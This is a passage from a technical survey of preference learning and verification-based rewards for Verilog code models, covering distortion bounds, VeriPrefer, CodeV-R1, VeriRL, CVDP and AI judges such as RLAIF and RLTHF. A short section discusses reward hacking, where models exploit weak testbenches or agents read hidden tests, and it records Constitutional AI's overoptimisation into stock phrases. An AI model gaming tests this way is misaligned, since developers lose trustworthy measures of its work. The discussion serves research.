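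Because both answers in each pair were correct, the experiment left out the cases where backtracking is most useful. A judge would presumably prefer the backtracking answer if the direct one were wrong. Suppose both approaches solve 70 problems out of 100 and only backtracking solves another 20. If the judge prefers the direct answer in 72% of the pairs where both are correct, the direct answer wins about 50 comparisons and the backtracking answer wins about 40. Rankings would then favour the approach that solves 20 fewer problems. The result could reverse if there were fewer problems that both approaches solve.

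Zhao and colleagues argue that instruction-following and safety training suffer less because they depend less on strategies of this kind. Giving the new time, as in the earlier message to the interviewer, is better on nearly every similar request, so the habit wins most comparisons and also has the highest total. The explanation is plausible, but the team tested only reasoning problems. Developers could tell annotators to reward backtracking, but only if they already knew that it helps.

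### When judges disagree

Disagreement among judges causes a separate loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which Zhao and colleagues build on, studies users who get different utilities, between 0 and 1, from the same answers. Each user chooses answer x over answer y with probability σ(b · (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's utility and b measures how consistently users choose what they prefer.

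If each user makes only one comparison, then even with infinitely many users no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ)

With b = 5, a user who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the first 99.3% of the time. At this value of b, the limit is about 2.5.

For example, say a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group chooses A about 38% of the time, because they hardly care which answer they get. Overall, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, while that of every other answer is 0.08.

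This limit does not grow with the number of answers, because users' inconsistency conveys some information about how strong their preferences are. It grows with b, so the worst case is worse when users are more consistent. RLHF and DPO do worse than the limit. For large b, their worst-case distortion is at least about twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with b when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as is usually required.

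A method called Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. In the bug-fixing example, it would still choose A rather than C if the judges were perfectly consistent, because A wins two thirds of its comparisons with each rival.

Telling users apart can reduce the loss, much as recognising the third request would in that example. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) trained a policy that responds differently to different groups of users in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

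### Asking how much better

Judges can record roughly how strongly they prefer an answer without giving exact scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. If a win required a gap of at least 0.3, C would tie with A on the first two bug-fixing requests and win the third. C would also beat B on the first two and tie on the third, so C would come out ahead. The team warns that this suits only a narrow set of problems, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails. NVIDIA's specialist judges also recorded coarse strengths of preference, by comparing answers on a scale from −3 to 3.

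Some numerical scores from people, tests or rubrics would help more. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed limit if the number of scores grows with the square of the logarithm of m. Going from 100 abilities to 10,000 would require about four times as many scores. With rankings alone, the lower bound on distortion would grow tenfold.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar limit for a single developer's preferences, and tried collecting numbers from people. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chat answer with another, and gathered more than 25,000 judgements. Their reward model minimises

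(r(x, a) − r(x, b) − w)²

where w is the amount the labeller would pay to get answer a instead of b. They tested a version of DPO based on the same idea. On new pairs it favoured the better answer about as often as ordinary DPO, 51.6% of the time compared with 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the amount offered, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, with 55.6% compared with 66.7%, which fits their claim that it concentrates on larger improvements. However, nobody paid any money, and people may name sums they would not actually spend.

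Other researchers still use only ordinal information. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the sizes of a reward model's scores with their ranks, because training a model on rankings gives no reason to trust the sizes. This avoids relying on misleading numbers but cannot restore the missing preference strengths. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds training losses from several voting rules, which makes the trade-offs between the rules explicit but does not remove them.

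Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that naming a sum made each comparison take roughly 6% to 10% longer. An engineer who spends two hours comparing two agent runs would need about 7 to 12 more minutes, but the company would still have to find the engineer and pay for those two hours.

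## VeriPrefer and its successors: letting circuit simulation rank the answers

In *Insights from Verification*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used circuit simulation to produce preference labels. They had a language model write two circuits for each specification, ran both through the same testbench, and labelled the one that passed more tests as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO and called the result VeriPrefer.

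The method needs a testbench for every specification instead of a human judge. Public collections of Verilog rarely include testbenches, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write thousands of them.

### How GPT-4o wrote the testbenches

The team began with PyraNet, a public dataset of 692,238 entries that commercial language models had generated and graded. They kept the entries that had a description and were in the top two of six quality levels, which left 86,672. A language model then wrote a specification for each piece of code, covering its ports, timing and internal signals. The team used these specifications and the code for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models could already write simple modules, so for the next stage the team took only the 8,291 designs longer than 50 lines.

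GPT-4o produced each testbench in four steps, which the team calls analyse, draft, improve and rectify. It first read the specification without the code and listed the three most important functions and five test cases. It then drafted a testbench that applies the inputs for each case and prints the expected and actual outputs. If the draft did not compile, GPT-4o received the error log and tried again.

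The third step used line coverage, the share of lines in the original code that run during a test. In the team's example, a serial audio encoder, 26 of 31 lines ran, or 84%. If coverage was below 90%, GPT-4o received a list of the missed lines and added test cases to run them.

Finally, the simulator ran the testbench on the original code. GPT-4o often predicts the wrong outputs because it cannot execute a circuit, so it had up to three rounds to remove mismatches with the actual outputs. The pipeline discarded any design that still failed a step after the allowed attempts, which left 6,704 designs, or 81%, with a valid testbench.

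### About 2,000 pairs for each model

The team fine-tuned six open models, and each generated two circuits for every specification that had a testbench. If either circuit failed to compile, the team discarded both. They ended up with 1,782 to 2,267 pairs per model, so only about 27% to 34% of the specifications produced a usable pair. Ties between the two circuits were probably common, since many testbenches had only about five cases.

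The table shows how often one of these models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, was correct on its first attempt. The last column gives the average gain from DPO over all six models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Original model | After SFT | After DPO | Average gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-Human | 33.6% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 1.9 |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 28.6% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 2.2 |
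| RTLLM v2 | 40.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 1.8 |

DPO improved all six models on these three benchmarks and on VerilogEval v2, so the gain is probably real, but it is small. RTLLM v1.1 has only 29 designs, so the 3.2-point gain there is about one more design solved. The team also reports that its largest model scored 61.9% on VerilogEval-Human, 8.6 points above earlier Verilog models. That model had already reached 61.1% before DPO, so nearly all of the lead came from fine-tuning and a stronger starting model.

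Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of continuing from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

| Further training | RTLLM v2 | VerilogEval v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| SFT on the circuits that passed | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| DPO, ranked by tests passed | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| DPO, ranked by similarity of wording to the original code | 52.6% | 48.2% |
| DPO, ranked by tests, including circuits that failed to compile | 49.3% | 47.6% |
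| PPO, rewarded by share of tests passed | 49.3% | 45.4% |

Imitating the circuits that passed did little to help, so the rejected circuits seem to carry much of the useful information. The fine-tuned model's own probabilities also barely distinguished good circuits from bad ones. The circuit that passed more tests was more predictable to the model in only 52.3% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%.

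The fourth row complicates the argument that simulation matters, because ranking circuits by how closely their code resembled the original code did slightly better on RTLLM v2 than ranking them by testbench results. But the testbench ranking was clearly better when the model had five attempts, with at least one success on 66.4% of designs, compared with 62.0% for the similarity ranking.

### When the original code is wrong

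The last step of the pipeline prompts GPT-4o to "modify the Expected result in the testbench to match the actual output". The original code's output therefore counts as correct, even if the code has a bug.

Suppose a counter should run from 0 to 15, but the original code returns to 0 after 14. GPT-4o writes a test with an expected value of 15 after fifteen clock ticks. The simulation shows 0, so GPT-4o changes the expected value to 0. If the model later writes one counter that reaches 15 and another with the original bug, the faulty one passes this test and the correct one fails. DPO then trains the model towards the faulty counter. The error could also spread to the specification, since a language model wrote that from the code too.

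High line coverage doesn't prevent this, because a line counts as covered if it runs once, regardless of what it does. The earlier testbench that could not distinguish the two counters' resets would reach 100% line coverage if it also let the circuits count.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* that some of VeriPrefer's testbenches reject even the code they came from, which the last step is supposed to prevent.

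### A testbench built by rules

Zhu and colleagues used a program, rather than a language model, to build their testbenches. The program analyses the reference code to find its inputs, outputs, clock and reset, including whether the reset is synchronous. It then feeds the same random inputs to the reference and the new circuit and compares their outputs each time the clock changes. For an ordinary circuit with a clock and one reset, it runs 100 sequences of 1,000 clock changes with the reset applied as intended, then another 100 sequences of the same length with the reset switching on and off at random. The new circuit fails if its outputs differ from the reference in any of the 200,000 comparisons. The random resets should expose the difference between the two counters.

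The team compared their program with testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3, a language model. They first tested reference circuits against themselves. Their program wrongly rejected 0.3% of them, while DeepSeek-V3's testbenches rejected 7.6%. Then they had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle bugs into clocked circuits. The program caught 65% of the bugs, compared with 40% for the testbenches.

The program is also fast. It checks about 15 circuits a second, so it could check 4,500 in the five minutes an engineer might need to compare two short answers. But it misses 35% of subtle bugs. If half of a model's circuits were correct and the other half had bugs like these, 50 correct circuits and about 17 faulty ones out of every 100 would pass, so about a quarter of the rewarded circuits would be wrong.

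The program still needs a reference circuit and a description that matches it. Zhu and colleagues collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub, had DeepSeek-V3 describe each one, and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write new code from the description. They used an example for reinforcement learning only if the new code behaved like the original. If DeepSeek-V3 had described the faulty counter as running from 0 to 15, DeepSeek-R1 would probably have written a correct one, and the team would have dropped the example because the two counters behaved differently. A bug can still get through if the description includes it, but then the model being trained is asked for the faulty behaviour. After removing examples that were too easy, the team had about 3,100 left.

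### GRPO: scoring a group of attempts

Zhu's team gave each circuit a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and its answer had the right format, and 0 otherwise. With a verifiable reward like this, there is no need to rank anything or to fit a reward model. They trained with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the policy make several attempts at the same request and compares each reward with the average of the group:

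A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i, its advantage, says how far the attempt was above or below average. GRPO then raises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

minus a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits each update much as PPO does. Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no value function, because the group's average serves as the baseline.

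Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, used GRPO with a more graded reward. A circuit that passes every test gets 2.0. One that fails but is valid Verilog gets 0.1 plus a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its structure resembles the reference code, and invalid code gets 0. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the counter:

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes every test | 2.0 | 1.64 |
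| B | Valid but faulty, structure score 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.07 |
| C | Valid but faulty, structure score 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.59 |
| D | Invalid code | 0.0 | −0.98 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.76. Training makes A more likely and the others less likely, D most of all.

Now suppose A had also been faulty and received 0.3. The mean would fall to about 0.33 and the standard deviation to 0.25, so B's advantage would rise to 1.51. B would be reinforced almost as strongly as the correct circuit was before, because dividing by the standard deviation hides how poor the whole group was. That could help a weak model get started, but it also rewards the model for copying the look of a correct circuit.

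With rewards of only 0 and 1, a model learns as little from a group of attempts that all succeed as from a group that all fail. If the model solves a problem 5% or 95% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Zhu's variant discards groups that don't contain both and generates more. As the model improved, the variant had to discard more groups, so the team adjusted the number of attempts during training. This made training 1.25 times as fast overall.

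### VeriRL: from test scores back to pairs

In VeriRL, Teng and colleagues combined simulation with a learned reward model. GPT-4o-mini wrote five to ten testbenches for each of about 53,000 problems, and another model wrote ten designs for each problem. The team paired two designs if the better one passed more than 80% of its tests, the worse one passed at least some, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 240,000 such pairs, then used it to train the policy.

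Unlike VeriPrefer, the rule excludes pairs in which both designs are poor. Teng's team also changed some of the scores. When a design passed fewer than 20% of its tests, the model tried to repair it, and the design received the average score of its repaired versions. The team did this because a design with sound logic can fail over a small syntax error. But a design that passed 10% of its tests could score 0.9 if its two repairs passed 80% and 100%, and the reward model might learn to prefer a circuit that hardly works. In the team's experiments, rescoring raised first-attempt success on VerilogEval-Human from 53.2% to 65.3%, so the useful examples apparently outweighed the misleading ones.

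All four teams trained a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters and tested it on the 156 problems of VerilogEval-Human.

| Model | Examples from simulation | Original model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPrefer | 1,796 pairs | 33.6% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| VeriReason | 1,892 specifications | 23.9% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| CodeV-R1 | 3,100 specifications | 31.9% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
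| VeriRL | 240,000 pairs | 31.0% | 42.1% | 69.3% |

The teams got scores from 23.9% to 33.6% for what should be much the same starting model, so a gap of a few points between two papers means little. In the first three rows, imitation contributed far more than reinforcement learning. VeriRL's last step combined reinforcement learning with a further round of fine-tuning on 39,000 of the model's own best answers, so its much larger gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

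Reinforcement learning helped CodeV-R1 more on RTLLM v1.1, where its score rose from 57.4% to 72.9%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the examples CodeV-R1 learned to imitate, scored 64.8% on that benchmark but stayed ahead on VerilogEval-Human. CodeV-R1's whole training took about 2,656 GPU hours.

### Scores or pairs

Test scores can show how strongly one circuit should be preferred to another, but VeriPrefer keeps only which one scored higher. It treats a circuit that passes five tests and one that passes four the same way as a pair that passes five and none. A circuit that passes one test also beats one that passes none, so DPO can push the model towards a design that fails almost every test. A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise avoids rewarding such designs, but it ignores partial progress.

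The share of tests passed is an imperfect measure of quality too. A counter that passes nine tests out of ten may be useless if the one it fails is the only test that checks the reset.

GRPO also has the advantage of scoring the policy's current attempts, whereas VeriPrefer's pairs all come from the model before DPO. But the experimental results conflict on which method works better. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO by 3.1 points on RTLLM v2. On VerilogEval-Human, Teng and colleagues report 47.6% for DPO and 69.3% for VeriRL. Without the rescoring and a special weighting of examples, however, their reinforcement learning reached only 53.2%, so most of that gap comes from their additions. None of the papers compares DPO and GRPO on the same tests and data.

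### Have the models learned to cheat the tests?

These four papers offer little direct evidence of reward hacking, though it is an obvious danger when a program scores the answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues suspect it in their PPO experiment, where the model got worse even though its reward was the share of tests passed, but they don't show any circuits that exploit the tests. Their PPO settings could be at fault instead, because PPO also did worse than the fine-tuned model when the reward was similarity to the original code.

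Weak tests leave room for it. Zhu and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of up to 60% for the tests in a widely used set of programming-contest problems. In the earlier experiment with student judges, training a model to pass two easy tests barely increased the number of correct programs it wrote.

An agent has more ways to cheat than a model that writes one answer, because it might find and read the tests. In their experiments with chip-design agents, Du and Pinckney hid the tests and reference solutions, and left file paths and raw logs out of the short progress reports. Their system also removed from the agents' instructions advice that would have leaked the tests. These precautions make cheating harder, but they don't fix gaps in the tests.

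### CVDP: problems written by engineers

VerilogEval no longer distinguishes between strong systems. The best ones score above 95%, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), partly because the circuits average only 16 lines. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder benchmark from NVIDIA, CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers, each with more than four years' experience, wrote 1,313 problems, and the team kept 783 after checking their quality. Of these, 166 are for agents that can use tools. *ACE-RTL* (2026), which describes a Verilog agent, argues that CVDP is closer to practical design because its problems are far longer and more varied.

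Most of the work went into problems that a program can grade. Each problem has a reference solution and usually a hidden set of simulated tests.

In June 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt. Its best results were 53% at fixing bugs and 48% at writing circuits from specifications. It solved only 6% of the problems that involved writing the part of a testbench that checks the outputs, and no model solved more than 11% of those. Many of the failed testbenches were not valid code.

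This is a concern for VeriPrefer and VeriRL, whose testbenches came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Pinckney and colleagues didn't report results for those two models, but GPT-4.1, GPT-4o's successor, solved 10% of the checker problems. The comparison is a little unfair, because VeriPrefer's pipeline gave GPT-4o the original code and several attempts for each testbench. Newer models may also be much better at writing testbenches.

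Scores for 2026 cover only parts of CVDP. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) found no earlier study that had tested agents on it with tools, as intended. Du and Pinckney's comparison of May 2026 used 24 CVDP tasks, of which the best agents solved half. In total, the three agents they tested succeeded in 13 of 18 attempts at writing a circuit from a specification, but in only 8 of 18 at fixing bugs, 7 of 18 at refining existing code and 5 of 18 at completing a design. They seem to be better at writing new circuits than at working inside a large project. These results are not comparable with the 34% from 2025, because the selection of tasks is small and avoids commercial software.

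### Learning from failed runs without changing the model

Du and Pinckney also used simulation to improve an agent without training it. Their method, Trace2Skill, rewrites the agent's "skill", the instructions it reads before starting. For each task, the agent tries four versions of the skill, four times each. GPT-5 reads the records of the runs and lists what helped and what went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then uses this list to write new versions of the best skill, and the process repeats for five generations.

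The system chooses the best skill by

score = pass rate + 0.1225 · U

where U is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects partial progress and the quality of the instructions. One more success in four attempts adds 0.25 to the score, which is more than U can ever add. U therefore matters only when two skills have the same pass rate, as when every run fails. In one recorded case, a skill passed three times out of four with a U of 0.559, so it scored 0.75 + 0.1225 × 0.559, or about 0.82, and beat the other three.

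Partial progress includes how many hidden tests passed, whether the agent reached compilation and simulation, and whether it edited the right files. The system can therefore learn from a failed run. In 96 runs, a version of the progress measure correlated at 0.90 with final success, but hidden test results are the measure's largest component, so the two were bound to be related.

The team tried the method on the eight tasks that their agent had failed in every initial attempt. With evolving instructions, the agent solved three of them at least once. When it could also request progress reports during a run, it solved six, and 33.6% of all its attempts passed. On one task, assembling a small processor from existing parts, all 80 attempts failed without the reports and 35 succeeded with them.

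The agent's processor often worked in its own simulation but failed to compile in the hidden test environment. The system learned rules such as reading the existing parts before connecting them and including a certain file exactly once. These rules are useful, but they are more about assembling the project than designing a processor. In a successful run that Du and Pinckney print, the hidden check was a single smoke test, a quick test of basic function.

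The improvement from none of eight tasks to six also overstates the benefit of the instructions. The initial agent had four attempts at each task, whereas the evolving one had 80, and it solved one of the six tasks only once. An agent with a 1 in 80 chance of success would fail four times in a row about 95% of the time, so the initial agent might also have solved that task with more attempts. It is fairer to compare the two versions that had 80 attempts, where the progress reports raised the number of solved tasks from three to six.

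Du and Pinckney developed and tested each skill on the same task, and earlier trials suggested that skills transfer poorly between tasks. A chip company could use this method to avoid both rankings and training, but it would need a reliable set of tests for each new task before the agent could start learning. Engineers often write those tests as part of the same project.

### What simulation leaves unjudged

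Simulation shows how a circuit behaves, but engineers also care about power, speed and area. Under CodeV-R1's reward, a circuit twice as large as necessary gets the same reward of 1 as a compact circuit. The reward can also penalise a faster design. Engineers often speed up a circuit by splitting a calculation over several clock ticks, so that each step is shorter. The right answer then appears a tick or two later than in the reference, so a test that compares outputs at every clock change rejects the design.

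CVDP has 41 problems on improving existing code, including its quality of results (measures such as power and area). Design tools can calculate these measures, so a developer could add them to the reward, but someone would still have to decide how much each should count.

A testbench also can't measure whether the next engineer will understand the code. Code with signals named a1 to a40 simulates just as well as code with meaningful signal names. A person will probably have to judge readability, as with ChipNeMo's hardest scripts.

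When a specification is ambiguous, as the request for the counter was, whoever wrote the test decides what it means. Zhu and colleagues' filter removes many such requests, because DeepSeek-R1 would often have written code for the other meaning. This makes the reward more accurate but probably leaves the model with little experience of unclear requests. A reward for matching code also does not train the model to ask what a request means, as an engineer would.

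Another 123 of CVDP's problems require a model to match code with its specification or answer questions about a design. These answers can't be simulated, so Pinckney and colleagues scored the matching problems by how closely the answers followed the reference wording, and used OpenAI's language model o4-mini to grade the answers to questions. On average, o4-mini gave its own answers the highest marks for questions about circuits and the joint highest for questions about testbenches.

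## RLTHF and AI judges: replacing most human rankings with a model's

Simulation can rank two circuits by the tests they pass, but a developer needs another way to rank two explanations of a circuit. One option is to use a language model, whose judgements are called AI feedback and cost far less than a person's. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, February 2025) proposed a compromise called reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, in which a language model ranks every pair of answers and people correct only the rankings that look doubtful. In its experiments, people labelled 6% to 7% of the pairs, but the tasks were everyday chat and summaries of Reddit posts, not long runs by expert agents.

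### Constitutional AI: judging by written principles

The idea of AI feedback is a few years older. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using 16 written principles and a few worked examples, without human labels for harmfulness.

The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. Such a model might recommend an app when asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. They had it criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

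Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model read both answers and one of the principles, and estimated the probability that each answer was the less harmful one. People still judged helpfulness. The team trained a reward model on the 182,831 AI comparisons of harm and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then continued with reinforcement learning as usual.

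Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours the AI labels, because the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The older human labels came from workers who had often rewarded evasion. With AI labels, though, a developer who changes their mind about evasion can rewrite a principle instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

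The reward model could still be overoptimised. After too much training, the assistant added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

### RLAIF: the same training with either kind of label

Unlike Bai's team, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google directly compared human and AI labels on the same task in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one set of models on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2 Large, a language model, and called the second method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

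The judge wrote out its reasoning about two answers, then gave a probability that each was better. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so the team asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If answer a got 0.8 when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, its label was 0.7. The reward model then minimised

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

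where p is the label and d is the score of a minus the score of the other answer. With p = 0.7, the loss is smallest when d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An ordinary label of 1 would keep pushing the two scores apart, however unsure the judge had been.

| What people measured | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 64% | 63% |
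| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred the summaries from the method using AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The judge agreed with people on 78% of the summaries, and Lee's team compare this with agreement of 73% to 77% among people. But the team had kept only the summaries on which a person had expressed a confident preference, which made the judge's task easier. On helpful replies, the judge's best agreement with people was 69%.

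People and models also tend to make different kinds of mistake. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training*, a 2025 guide to these methods, describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. If nine people each choose the better answer 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 95% of the time. Asking a model nine times doesn't help if it misses the same reset error every time. When Lee's team averaged several runs of the judge's reasoning, the judge's agreement with people fell.

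### RLTHF: finding the labels to correct

RLTHF tries to find the judge's mistakes without having people check every pair. First, GPT-4o labels all the pairs, following a short description of the task and what counts as a good answer. The developers train a reward model on these labels and calculate, for every pair,

Δ = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer

The reward model can disagree with a label it was trained on because it mainly learns the common patterns. Suppose GPT-4o usually preferred messages to the interviewer that gave the new time, but once chose a message without it. The reward model may still score the message with the time higher, which makes Δ negative for that pair. With invented scores, three pairs might look like this:

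| Preferred answer | Other answer | Δ | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Kept |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Uncertain, left out at first |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | A person checks it |

The developers sort all the pairs by Δ and look for two sharp bends in the curve. Most labels above the upper bend, or elbow, are probably right, while many below the lower bend, or knee, are probably wrong. If the elbow is at 1.2, the software reverses labels with a Δ below −1.2, because the reward model's scores contradict them so strongly. People start checking from −1.2, where a correction should be most useful.

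The next reward model trains on the pairs that look reliable and on the checked pairs, each repeated four times to give them more weight. Training at first leaves out the most doubtful 60% of the pairs between the elbow and the knee, and later rounds include more of them. The team worked on a random quarter of the data and added human labels for 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset for DPO.

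Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, the chat dataset later used for Rufus-Air, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. With human labels for 6% of the chat pairs (about 9,700), accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels for 7% of the summaries (about 6,500), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the resulting models to one trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

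| Labels used for DPO | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People label every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than using the same number of human labels on random pairs, so choosing the right pairs seems to matter. It also did slightly better than full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy pairs. The human labels were essential, since accuracy stayed near 75% on both datasets when the team ran five rounds without any.

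However, the "human" labels in these experiments came from the public datasets rather than new labelling, and the team had cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, reversed the labels that conflicted with its scores (25% for chat and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as the truth. This probably removed some real errors, since DPO worked better with the reversed labels. But it also made the labels fit patterns that a reward model can learn, and it required a human label for every pair. A company starting from nothing could not clean its labels this way, so it might need to check well over 7%.

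The possible saving is still large. The earlier estimate called for 33,000 chip-design rankings, which would cost about $6.9 million at two hours each and $105 an hour. If experts ranked only 7% of them, or 2,310, the cost would fall to about $485,000. Xu and colleagues also had in mind private data that only the customer's own experts can see in full, as at a chip company.

RLTHF assumes the first judge has a basic understanding of the task. Suppose GPT-4o consistently prefers circuits with neat comments and misses wrong resets. The reward model learns the same preference and gives these mislabelled pairs a high Δ, so people never check most of them. To catch such errors, people look at a sample of the most trusted pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 33 of 33,000 pairs. If 5% of the trusted pairs had the reset error, a sample of 33 would have an 18% chance of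 containing none.

### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

How often a general judge agrees with specialists therefore matters. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two language models' answers to 25 requests from their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, as did ten members of the public for each field.

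| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with the experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with the public | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 predicted the experts' choices only somewhat better than chance. Telling it to act as an expert raised its accuracy by four percentage points, which could be a single request out of 25.

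GPT-4 often overlooked the kinds of problems that the experts raised. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and the ketogenic diet. GPT-4 also praised answers for being detailed, while the experts often wanted something shorter that a client could follow. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sided with the public because the public supplies most of the preferences used in RLHF.

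These figures are old and come from few requests. GPT-4 also had to choose before giving its reasons, whereas Lee's team generally got better agreement by asking for the reasons first. A current model would probably do better, but a chip company would have to test that with its own engineers.

### Judging an agent's steps

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels on agents using a desktop computer. The 305 tasks had about nine subgoals each, and every subgoal depended on the ones before it. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

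The team then had language models label whole runs. The table shows how closely the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives a rare answer such as "not feasible" as much weight as a common one.

| Question about each step | Second human annotator | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
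| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents each. Sol was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed work, but a test can often check that. It was much weaker at judging progress, the label a developer would need to work out which of an agent's 200 steps deserve credit. It was also too optimistic, marking 5.1% of the cases as infeasible with the most reasoning and 9.7% with none, while people marked 15.3%.

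Wang and colleagues think progress and feasibility are partly subjective. A step that adds both a feature and a bug, for example, may or may not count as progress. But two people agreed with each other on these questions far more often than Sol agreed with them, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap.

AI judges did better in two other studies. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns by agents on four qualities, including whether the agent had checked its results. Its agreement with the average of three professionals was 0.851 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.874 among the professionals themselves. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge given explicit criteria agreed with people about whether the agent had succeeded in 97 of 100 runs on a phone. Both samples are small, and phone tasks need little expertise. Written criteria may also have made the judging much easier.

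People don't always agree on whether an agent succeeded either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled agents' runs on phone tasks, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

A company can test a judge without collecting rankings. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes taking a correct run, damaging it and asking the judge which version is better. It lists three errors to look for in the judge's answers: favouring the longer run, missing a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and missing a wrong value passed to a real tool. An engineer could make dozens of damaged copies from one good run of a timing tool, though these would reveal only the errors the engineer had thought of.

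### Can a model judge what it can't do?

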